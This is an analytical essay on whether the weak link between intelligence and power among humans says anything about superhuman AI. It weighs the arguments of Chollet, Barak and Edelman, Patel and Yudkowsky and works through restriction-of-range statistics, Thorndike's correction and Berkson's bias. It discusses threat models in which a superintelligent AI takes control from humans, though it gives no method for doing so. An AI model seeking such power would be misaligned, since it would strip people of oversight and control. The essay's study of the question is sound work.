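# Do weak returns to intelligence among humans tell us anything about superhuman AI?

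## The objection that clever people do not rule the world, and the reply

The weak-returns objection is that greater intelligence brings only limited power among humans, so superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) would have limited power too. The usual answer, the narrow-range reply, is that humans differ too little in intelligence for comparisons among them to show what a far larger difference would do.

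The dispute matters because many people who worry about advanced AI expect that a system much more intelligent than any human could take control away from humans. They infer power from intelligence, and the objection challenges that inference. Someone can accept the objection and still believe that AI will soon surpass people at mathematics, engineering and most other skilled work.

### The objection as its holders put it

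The most detailed version of the objection comes from two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They accept that future systems may far outdo humans at processing information, and ask in which jobs that advantage would matter. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because a leader has to plan years ahead among many other actors, and events soon become too chaotic for anyone to predict. They then look for the same pattern among people.

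Their evidence about humans is a table of test scores. Intelligence tests measure cognitive ability, which here means how well a person does on reasoning tasks relative to other people. Testers usually report it as an intelligence quotient (IQ), on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average (85 to 115), and about one in 740 scores more than three SDs above it (over 145).

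The scores come from Swedish army enlistment tests, which *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) links to later records of occupation and income. The study covers Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980, about nine in ten of whom went through enlistment. The written test covers problem solving, induction and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension, and yields a score from 1 to 9 that the researchers treat as an IQ score. The mean is 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score from 1 to 9 for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

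| Occupation (men) | Cognitive score | Distance from the average man | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | +0.4 SD | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | +0.6 SD | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | +0.85 SD | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | +0.6 SD | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | +0.7 SD | 6.6 | 802 |
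| Medical doctors | 7.4 | +1.2 SD | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | +0.9 SD | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | +1.0 SD | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | +0.9 SD | 5.8 | 513 |

Chief executives of large firms score about 0.85 SD above the average man, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Doctors score about 1.2 SD above average, equivalent to about 118, but earn a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skill that IQ approximates were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, at roughly +3 SD, and they plainly do not. Barak and Edelman mention the possibility that firms are hiring the wrong people and would do better with cleverer ones, but they doubt it because executive pay is so high that such a large mistake should not last.

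The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, reaches a similar conclusion without data. He points out that physicists do not run the world, and suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He attributes power to authority and trust, which let one person direct the work of many. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because of his reasoning ability.

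François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, made an earlier version of this argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. In the passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he accepts that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed in life than a person with an IQ of 70. Above 130, he says, the relation no longer holds, and there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have an impact in their field. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported a score of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had a score of 124. By his estimate, roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and he asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as significant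 as Watson's. Brendan Dixon agrees with Chollet in Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* and calls such people's lives "rather banal".

Chollet's explanation is that a lack of intelligence seldom holds very able people back. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he would otherwise have stayed a patent clerk.

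Boaz Barak responded to Chollet's essay when it appeared. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Boaz, 2017), he agrees that the individuals who changed history typically did not do so through intelligence alone, and mentions the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he rejects Chollet's claim that science advances only at a steady pace. He thinks a simulated population of even average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

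People who hold this objection do not all expect the same future. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. He also cites the economist Garett Jones's observation that IQ predicts the fortunes of nations much better than those of individuals, because clever people benefit their neighbours. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. A reader's reply printed with Patel's essay counters that thousands of near-identical copies of one AI model, all working for the same ends, would themselves be a group whose members benefit from each other's intelligence. If the objection succeeds, it rules out only the case in which one system gains power simply by outthinking everybody.

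### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Patel's essay grew out of a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His companion answered that the most intelligent people alive must then be Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

If "intelligent" means "able to get what one wants", then more intelligence brings more power by definition. The weak-returns objection is then trivially false, and no data on conscripts could show otherwise. But a writer who describes a superintelligent system as one that achieves its goals better than all of humanity has also assumed that it is powerful, and still has to show that anyone could build such a system by making models better at coding or mathematics. Patel points to this gap when he says that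 training on economically valuable tasks is not strongly tied to power.

The objection must therefore be about intelligence in the other sense, cognitive ability as tests measure it, which makes it a claim that could be true or false. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a similar distinction. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technological artifacts. A person today has far more techne than a hunter-gatherer with an equally good brain.

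Unlike octopuses, humans have nuclear weapons. Anyone who prefers not to call this a difference in intelligence still has to say what caused it and whether a machine could have more of the same thing.

### Correlation, slope and what the human numbers show

"Weak returns" can mean two things, and the statistics for them differ. A correlation describes how closely two quantities move together in a given group. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for points that lie exactly on a rising line. Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, defines the predictive validity of an intelligence test as a correlation of this kind, between the test score and some measure of success. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between cognitive score and years of schooling, and of only 0.17 between cognitive score and an earnings measure. (That measure compares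 people of the same age, education level, sector and municipality, so it leaves out whatever ability earns by way of a degree.)

The slope is how much the outcome changes, on average, for each unit of ability. In a hypothetical town, each extra IQ point goes with 1,000 kronor more in yearly pay, or 15,000 kronor per standard deviation (15 points). If nothing else affected pay, the correlation would be 1. If luck, health, connections and ambition add further variation with a standard deviation of 75,000 kronor, the slope stays the same but the correlation drops to about 0.2. A resident with an IQ of 115 will then earn more than a resident with an IQ of 100 only about 56 times in 100. Somebody who looked around this town would say that intelligence hardly matters there, although each extra point still goes with 1,000 kronor more in pay on average.

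The Swedish table supports the objection less than it seems to. Within business, the cognitive score rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. It also rises in politics, from 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils to 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Dal Bó and colleagues published the figures as evidence that Swedish democracy selects able people.

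The demand that leaders come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability is also much too strict. Suppose a post goes to the one person in a thousand who ranks highest on a mixture of qualities that includes cognitive ability. If everything is normally distributed, the people chosen average about 3.4 SD above the mean on the mixture, and their average cognitive ability is 3.4 SD multiplied by the correlation between ability and the mixture. An average of +0.85 SD then corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. An average of +3 SD would require a correlation of about 0.9, which would mean that almost nothing except cognitive ability counted. Large-firm executives also fall far short of the top 0.1 percent on the leadership score. They average about 0.9 SD above the mean for interviewed men, hardly more than their lead in cognitive ability, but this doesn't suggest that leadership skills are unimportant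 for leading.

A related weakness of Chollet's examples is that people with moderately high scores are so numerous. About 8 percent of people, some 600 million, have an IQ between 120 and 135. Chollet puts the number at 170 or above at 50,000 (a normal distribution with an SD of 15 implies fewer, about 11,000). Even if each of those 50,000 were a thousand times likelier than someone in the larger group to make a great discovery, the larger group would still produce twelve times as many great discoverers. We should therefore expect to find people like Feynman and Watson in the 120s whether or not an IQ of 170 helps.

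After these corrections, the objection still holds that cognitive ability contributes to power among humans, but that other factors together contribute more. This is a modest claim, and I think both sides accept it.

### The narrow-range reply

The reply accepts that finding and denies that it carries over to machines. As numbered premises it runs:

1. Humans occupy a small part of the possible range of cognitive ability.
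2. Within a small part of a range, even a strong effect of ability looks weak beside everything else that differs between people.
3. Outside that part, the returns to ability (the income, wins or influence that added ability brings) may be as large as they are inside it, or larger.

Therefore the weak relation between intelligence and power among humans says little about the power of a system far outside the human range.

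Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had argued that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, the rare humans with extreme IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that those people did not have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. He describes humans as "compressed into one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space".

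He supports premise 1 with an argument from genetics. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If a complex mental mechanism needed ten separate parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal in the species, and individuals can differ only in its details. This argument makes it likely that all humans share one design, but it doesn't settle how widely performance can vary within that design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is substantial relative to the space below it, but leaves aside how far the space extends above.

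The imaginary town illustrates premise 2. A resident there with a lead of 15 IQ points over another earns more 56 times in 100. If the slope and the role of luck stay the same, a newcomer who is 20 SD ahead of an average resident out-earns that resident more than 99 times in 100. The returns to ability are the same in both cases, and only the size of the gap differs. The calculation assumes that the line continues far beyond anyone who has ever lived in the town. It also assumes that "20 SD ahead" means something, which is not obvious for a scale that ranks people against each other.

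Premise 3 is that the line continues, and Yudkowsky responds by comparing species. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon, so studying differences among chimpanzees would have been a poor guide to what a better brain could do. He also cites the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play it far better than any human. Anyone who infers a limit on machines from the best humans has to explain why the inference fails for Go but holds for, say, making money on the stock market.

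The comparison with chimpanzees is disputable. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans owe their lead more to passing on knowledge than to individual intelligence. They compare our species to a computer that can already run any program, so a more intelligent individual no longer makes much difference. They say Isaac Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he was born later. If they are right, the step from chimpanzee to human happened once and gives no reason to expect another. Go is also a weaker case than it looks because, unlike governing a country, it has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a program can play it millions of times.

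In the discussion that followed the essay, a commenter replied to Barak that even the extremes of human planning ability may be "pretty close together in the grand picture of possible long-term planning abilities". If so, the commenter argued, luck and other factors would decide who leads among humans, and a system well outside the human range could still have a distinct advantage. Barak agreed that he could not rule this out, but said there is no evidence for such a jump.

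The reply is stronger against some versions of the objection than others. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which a mind with a hundred times the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking a million times faster, could get a great deal done. In that world, von Neumann would have been about as impressive as he was in ours. His career is therefore almost no evidence about whether we live in such a world, and the same is true of the moderate test scores of Swedish executives. The reply is weaker against Chollet's claim that added ability stops helping above an IQ of about 130. That claim is about how much each increase in ability helps, and the narrow range of human ability does not by itself make that gain smaller. If careful measurement found that the returns do fall to zero among the ablest humans, that would be some evidence of a limit, and a defender of premise 3 would have to explain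 why they should rise again at higher levels of ability.

Even if the reply succeeds completely, it only removes one reason to believe that AI's power is limited, and gives no reason to expect a superhuman system to be powerful. Under Premise 3, returns outside the human range *may* be large, but it doesn't follow that they *are*. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is judging whether Chollet's arguments are valid, and leaves the full case for an intelligence explosion to be made elsewhere. The reply also doesn't address arguments for a limit that don't rely on comparing people with each other. For example, Barak and Edelman believe that the affairs of companies and countries are too chaotic for anyone to foresee beyond a certain point. If they are right, that limit would apply to any mind, however intelligent.

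## What a narrow sample does to a correlation

The second premise of the narrow-range reply is that even a strong effect of ability looks weak among people who differ little in ability. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A correlation falls when the people in a study vary less than the population of interest. Most of the premise is arithmetic, which we can check with a made-up example.

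### Ability plus noise

Suppose that a person's result in some activity is the sum of two things:

outcome = ability + noise

The noise stands for everything besides ability that affects the outcome, such as luck, health and connections. It is independent of ability, with a mean of zero and an SD of 3 units. One extra unit of ability raises the outcome by one unit on average, so the slope is 1.

When two quantities are unrelated, the squares of their SDs add up. If ability has an SD of s, the outcome therefore has an SD of √(s² + 9). The correlation is the SD of ability divided by the SD of the outcome:

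correlation = s / √(s² + 9)

| | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| SD of ability | 1 | 10 |
| SD of noise | 3 | 3 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Share of the variation in outcomes that ability explains | 10% | 92% |

The last row is the square of the correlation. Ability has exactly the same effect in both groups, but someone who knew only the narrow group would probably conclude that ability hardly matters, while someone who knew only the wide group would conclude that almost nothing else matters.

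*Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, a statistical note for medical researchers, shows the same effect in real measurements of patients' body mass index and abdominal circumference. The correlation falls as the range of body mass index narrows, and it must be zero among patients who all have the same index. The best-fitting line stays the same in every range, apart from random variation.

Suppose two people compete and the higher outcome wins. Their noise is independent, so the difference between their noise has an SD of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 units. Someone with a 1-unit lead in ability wins about 59% of the time, and someone with a 10-unit lead wins about 99% of the time. So ability can be only weakly related to success within a narrow group even if someone far above that group would almost certainly beat anyone in it.

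### Thorndike's correction

Psychologists met this problem in hiring. An employer tests the applicants, takes on those with high scores and later finds out how well they work. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so the correlation between score and performance has to come from the people who got the job, whose scores vary less. The statistician Karl Pearson published corrections for this in 1903, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out the versions now in common use in 1949. The simplest, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* lists as "Thorndike Case 2", is

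r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, u is the SD of ability in the wide group divided by its SD in the narrow group, and r_c is the estimated correlation in the wide group.

The formula follows from the model above. If we measure outcomes in units of their SD in the narrow group, ability contributes an SD of r and noise contributes an SD of √(1 − r²). In the wide group, ability contributes u times as much and the noise is unchanged, so the correlation is ru divided by √(r²u² + 1 − r²). This is Thorndike's formula, rearranged. With r = 0.316 and u = 10, the numerator is 3.16 and the denominator is √10.9, or 3.30, which gives the correlation of 0.96 in the table.

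Two assumptions carry the derivation. The relation between ability and outcome must be a straight line, so that each extra unit of ability adds the same amount everywhere, and the noise must be equally large at every level of ability. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the figures that testing organisations publish for admission tests, adds that the errors must be independent of each other. It concludes that corrected correlations are untrustworthy as long as nobody has tested these assumptions, and complains that researchers prefer corrections that push their results upward. Its own remedy is to admit a random sample of applicants whatever their scores and see how they do after a year, which would make the correction unnecessary. (The obvious objection is that this is unfair to applicants who lose their places to chance.)

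Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can give the right answer even for some curved relations with uneven noise. This is possible because the derivation requires only that the best-fitting line has the same slope in both groups and that the points scatter around it by the same amount on average. Some curves meet both conditions, but nobody can tell from the narrow group alone whether a particular curve does.

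When u is large, the assumptions do nearly all the work. These are the corrected values for three correlations:

| Correlation in the narrow group | u = 1.5 | u = 3 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The middle row starts from the correlation between cognitive score and earnings that Dal Bó and colleagues found among comparable Swedish men. At u = 10 it becomes 0.87. Any positive correlation approaches 1 as u grows, because if the relationship is a straight line, a large enough lead in ability always outweighs a fixed amount of noise. So a defender of the narrow-range reply who puts a human correlation and a large u into the formula will get a high number whatever the truth about superhuman ability.

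### How the group was selected

How much a correlation shrinks depends on how people got into the group, and selection on ability itself has a large effect. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated how much various hiring practices narrow the spread of test scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by ability test score, the SD of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the SD among applicants, so u is 1.67. If the employer hires only the top tenth, the SD falls to 0.41 of the applicants' SD.

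Selecting people on something merely related to ability narrows the spread of ability much less than selecting on ability itself. Suppose the employer chooses by interview, and interview results correlate 0.5 with ability. The SD of ability is then 0.92 of its original value among the top half by interview, and 0.89 among the top tenth. A correlation of 0.5 is already generous, since Sackett and colleagues found none higher between ability tests and other common hiring methods. Measurement error in the test makes the narrowing smaller still.

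This matters for the weak-returns objection because no society picks its leaders by IQ test. For Swedish executives, the previous section estimated a correlation of only about 0.25 between cognitive ability and the mix of qualities that gets them the job. The SD of cognitive ability among people chosen that way would be about 97% of the general population's. If ability predicts success only weakly among them, restriction of range is a poor explanation.

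Selecting people on the sum of several traits can change how those traits correlate. Nylon Calculus' *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can't dribble* (2017) distinguishes this effect from restriction of range by simulating the draft, in which the teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) pick new players. The simulated prospects have several uncorrelated qualities. Among the best prospects overall, these qualities are negatively correlated, because anyone who is weak in one needs to be strong in another to rank that high.

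Real players show the same pattern. SCORE Network's *Berkson's Bias* (2026), a teaching module, compares height with offensive rating, a measure of how well a player attacks. Among all men in college basketball, the two have a modest positive correlation. Among those whom NBA teams later drafted, the taller players had been no better on offence in college than the shorter ones, and may have been worse. Height is still useful in basketball, but a short man reaches the NBA only if he is exceptionally good at something else.

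The bias is named after a researcher called Berkson. Downey describes falling for it himself in *Jumping to Conclusions*, when he thought he saw a relation between height and jumping ability among athletes, although the general population shows none. He also finds it in exam results in *Berkson Goes to College*. People who do well on one admission test usually do well on another, but at an elite university that admits partly on test scores, a student who is above average on one test is probably below average on the other.

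A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a player's performance is the sum of height and skill, which are unrelated and each have an SD of 1, and the league takes the top 1% of players by performance.

| | Everyone | The top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between height and skill | 0 | −0.82 |
| Correlation between height and performance | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Slope of performance on height | 1 | 0.18 |

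Thorndike's formula does not fix this. The SD of height in the league is 0.74, so u is 1.35, and the correction raises the correlation only from 0.30 to 0.39, when the correct value is 0.71. The slope within the league is also too low, at 0.18 units of performance per unit of height, because the taller players are on average less skilled.

Evidence about famous or powerful people can have this bias. Chollet chose his examples, Feynman and Watson, after they had already made great discoveries. If discovery takes a mixture of ability, drive, taste and luck, people who succeeded with less of one must have had more of the others. IQ will then look unimportant among them even if it helped them all.

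### The dispute over corrections in hiring research

Researchers have used these corrections most in hiring, and they disagree about how large the corrections should be. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They put the validity of tests of general mental ability (their correlation with later job performance) at 0.51. This was the standard figure for a long time, until Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31.

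They traced the 0.51 to Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies that used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US employment service test. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the studies, across many different jobs, and used the spread of their scores as an estimate of the spread among applicants to any one job. This gave a u of 1.5. But in about 80% of the studies, the researchers had tested people who were already in their jobs and had been hired by other means. Selection of that kind narrows the range of ability only slightly. To get a u of 1.5, nearly all the firms would have had to hire very selectively using another test that correlated 0.9 or more with this one. In 264 later studies of the same test, u was 1.06.

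A European analysis has a similar problem. It took an average u of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies and applied it to all of them. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this raised the validity from 0.29 to 0.62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested existing staff. The researchers had also inferred about half of the u values, rather than measuring them, from the share of applicants that firms hired, on the assumption that the firms selected on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues use university admissions to show that such an inference can be far off. At 174 American colleges and universities that offered places to 62% of applicants on average, selection on the SAT admission test alone would have produced a u of 1.54, but the actual u was 1.2.

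Sackett and colleagues' own estimate of 0.31 does not correct for range restriction. The average raw correlation in the studies is 0.24. Performance ratings are unreliable, because two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and dividing 0.24 by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.60 gives 0.31. Sackett and colleagues accept that this may be somewhat too low, but they prefer a small underestimate to a possibly large overestimate. Much of the disagreement is about the value of u. Putting 1.5 into Thorndike's formula would raise the 0.31 to about 0.44, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap to 0.51.

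Defenders of the higher figures soon objected. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the reasons for leaving studies of existing staff uncorrected. In reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* says that Sackett's group favours correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often do not report how employers chose the staff. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that because ability tests show similar raw correlations among applicants and existing staff, the range must be about equally narrow in both. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's group disputes this inference, partly because researchers, including the group itself, have used the terms for the two kinds of study loosely.

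*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) focuses on the outcome measured rather than the range of the sample. In Project A, a large US Army study, general mental ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, after correction for range. That difference is far larger than the one between 0.31 and 0.51. It may also be the more useful result for the debate about AI, because anyone who says that intelligence brings weak returns has to specify the outcome. Being good at a job and being rated good at it are different outcomes, and power probably depends on both.

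The dispute was still open in 2025. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the approach of Sackett and colleagues "flawed and misleading". Their main complaint is that it corrects some selection methods for range restriction but not others before comparing them, so a difference in rank may reflect only the difference in treatment. They want the same corrections for all methods, and checks on how much the results depend on the assumptions. Le, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, propose a new correction for indirect selection. The most accurate existing correction requires the spread of job performance among applicants, which employers hardly ever know. The new method estimates that spread from a simpler correction, and they tested it on simulated data. Kulikowski,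 Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, support the continued use of cognitive ability tests in hiring and admissions.

The size of the correction is "actively debated", according to a 2026 meta-analysis, *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*. It reports that Sackett's position implies raising raw correlations by 0 to 30% to correct for narrow range and unreliable outcome measures together, while the critics would raise them by 30% to over 70%. The meta-analysis leaves its own 100 correlations uncorrected. In its admissions example, it estimates that using the test improves the make-up of a cohort by 18 candidates in every 179 offered a place. The figure would be 23 with a 30% correction and 30 with a 70% correction.

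Everyone in this dispute accepts that restriction of range is real and that the algebra is right. They disagree about the value of u, over a range of roughly 1 to 1.7, even though the wider group consists of actual applicants whom someone could have tested. The narrow-range reply works only if u is 10 or more, for a wider group that nobody has observed.

### Low slopes and the straight line

Restriction of range can explain a low correlation but not a low slope. If a critic finds that people achieve only a little more for each additional SD of ability, we can't rebut that finding by pointing out that the human range is narrow.

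In the imaginary town of the previous section, the newcomer who is 20 SD ahead almost always out-earns an average resident, but by only 300,000 kronor a year on average. That is less than a quarter of the gap between doctors and the chief executives of large firms in the Swedish data. A large enough lead makes winning almost certain on any rising line, but the slope determines how much the winner gains. The fear that an AI would take control of a country depends on its gains being large as well as reliable.

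Critics who use slopes need to choose their samples carefully. In the basketball calculation, selection on a sum of traits cut the slope from 1 to 0.18, so a slope among chief executives or prizewinners proves little. The Swedish enlistment records are much better because they cover most men of the relevant ages, but the earnings measure compares men with the same level of education. Less able men who got as far in school as abler classmates may have had to make more effort or had more family support. Those advantages could also raise their earnings, which would hide part of what ability contributes.

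Comparing correlations between bands of ability is riskier than comparing slopes. Clearer Thinking divided people into three groups by IQ and warns that the division by itself tends to lower the correlations. Even so, the correlation was slightly higher towards the top of the IQ range for some outcomes, including educational level and personal income. Studies of the top percentile, covered in a later section, test more directly whether the slope flattens there.

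A second difficulty for the premise is that humanity is not a selected sample. Thorndike's formula estimates what a correlation would have been in the larger group from which a narrow one was selected, such as the applicants from whom a firm chose its staff. No one selected humans from a pool of possible minds, so the correlation between ability and income in a whole population is already the correct figure for that population. Defenders of the reply who speak of a narrow range are extrapolating from humans to something else, and a correction designed for selected samples does not justify that step.

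The extrapolation also assumes that the relationship is linear, which is the point in dispute. Suppose outcomes rise with ability up to 3 SD above the human average and then level off. So few people score above that point that ordinary human data would look almost the same as if the line continued. Yet in the model at the start of this section, someone 10 human SDs above average would then beat an average person about 76% of the time instead of 99%. A curve that steepens beyond the human range would be just as hard to detect in human data.

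The assumption that noise stays constant is equally open to doubt. If luck plays a larger part in contests between very able competitors, so that the SD of the noise is 30 instead of 3, a lead of 10 units wins only 59% of the time, the same as a lead of 1 unit did before. Barak and Edelman claim that the affairs of companies and countries are chaotic, which can be taken to mean that the noise in contests for power may be too large for any attainable lead in ability to outweigh.

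A critic who relies on slopes also has to make these assumptions. National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) notes that slopes, like correlations, are sensitive to departures from a straight line and from constant noise, and that selection can make this worse. A slope measured among humans is an average over the range of human ability. A critic who concludes from a low slope among humans that a superhuman system would gain little is extending the line beyond that range, just as far as a defender who concludes that it would gain a lot.

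## The "village idiot to Einstein" picture of human intelligence

To apply Thorndike's formula to machines, a defender of the narrow-range reply would have to know how much more widely possible minds vary than human minds do, but nobody has measured this. In place of a measurement, the debate has a well-known picture, which Yudkowsky used to draw in his lectures and published in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008).

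He first draws a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks to people who only deal with other people. On a second line, he puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The village idiot and Einstein are next to each other, well away from the chimpanzee.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the drawing and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He thought the right-hand side belonged to things like a computer the size of Jupiter, an idea he had met in fiction at age twelve, though he admits that fiction is not evidence. He also reproduces a scale that, according to Carl Shulman, some academics seem to have in mind. It spaces the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the professor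 and Einstein evenly, and puts a technologically enhanced "transhuman" between the professor and Einstein.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took over Yudkowsky's comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought it to a much wider audience.

### Headroom and effort

People have used the picture to support two claims. The headroom claim is that minds could be far more capable than any human. The effort claim is that once engineers have built an AI as capable as the least capable humans, they will need little further work to match the most capable.

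The narrow-range reply requires only that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. There could be enormous room above Einstein even if AI took a century to get there from the village idiot, or hardly any even if it took a day. The claim that this step takes little effort matters for forecasting. If it were true, Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an AI that reached chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the level of the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

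The two claims also need different scales, as Anna Salamon pointed out in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared. We could place minds on the line by how much design work it takes to build them, or by how much they can accomplish. She thought the step from chimpanzee to human obviously took much more design work than any step between humans, because it took evolution so much longer. She found it less clear that the step is also much larger in terms of accomplishment, especially if the accomplishment is new technology and we compare plain amounts rather than their logarithms.

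Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. He warned that a biased measure, such as how many times a mind has invented general relativity, can make the gap between Einstein and the village idiot as large as anyone likes. Accomplishments also depend on opportunity. If one copy of Einstein is sent to a lunatic asylum and another is free to do physics, they will have completely different records despite having the same mind.

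He also imagined a virus that killed so many people with high IQs that the whole distribution moved down by one SD. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who in the old world might have managed a McDonald's. We call people bright because of their rank among those around them, so the social distance between a physicist and a janitor is a poor guide to the difference between their minds. This is a fair warning about our impressions, but it doesn't show that the new physicists would do physics as well as the old ones, so the human range could still be wide.

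Another commenter complained that the drawing has no units. Everybody can agree on the order of the mouse, the chimpanzee and Einstein, but whether Einstein is 20% or ten times smarter than the commenter depends entirely on the scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and questions whether a single line can rank all intelligent beings.

### One brain design and its limits

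Yudkowsky puts Einstein close to the village idiot on the scale of intelligence because their brains have the same parts. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he regards any genetic differences between them as minor adjustments to the same design. His later argument against Chollet, that complex machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, supports the same point.

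One commenter objected that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so if we judge by shared brain parts, the distance from a mouse to Einstein would be tiny too.

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, says that two humans differ at about 1 in 1,000 positions in their DNA, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at about 1 in 100. By this count the chimpanzee is ten times as far from the village idiot as Einstein is, which fits the diagram. But Hsu takes the same figures to show that relatively few genetic changes can significantly affect cognitive ability. If a 1% difference separates us from chimpanzees, the 0.1% difference between two humans might also have a large effect on ability.

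The human range also looks wider or narrower depending on which abilities we compare. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without lessons, understand what other people want and believe, and know roughly how everyday objects move. They differ much more in deliberate reasoning, and in that ability alone Einstein may be further from the village idiot than the diagram suggests. Intelligence tests mainly measure this kind of reasoning, so the objection applies to cognitive ability.

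A separate argument for headroom is that biology limits human intelligence. *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the human level is not a natural plateau. Evolution left us there because of accidental limits, such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. Yudkowsky adds that evolution shaped our brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and that even with trillions of synapses we struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, far more than anyone has.

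These considerations make it unlikely that the best human is close to the best possible mind, but they don't show how much better a mind without these limits would perform. The gain is clearest for speed. A brain that worked exactly like a human one but a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, whether or not larger brains think better. To estimate the gain from size, we would also have to know how performance grows with the number of neurons. We can't infer from either limit how hard it would be to build a better mind, because engineers who don't have to fit a brain through the birth canal may still not know what to build.

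### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

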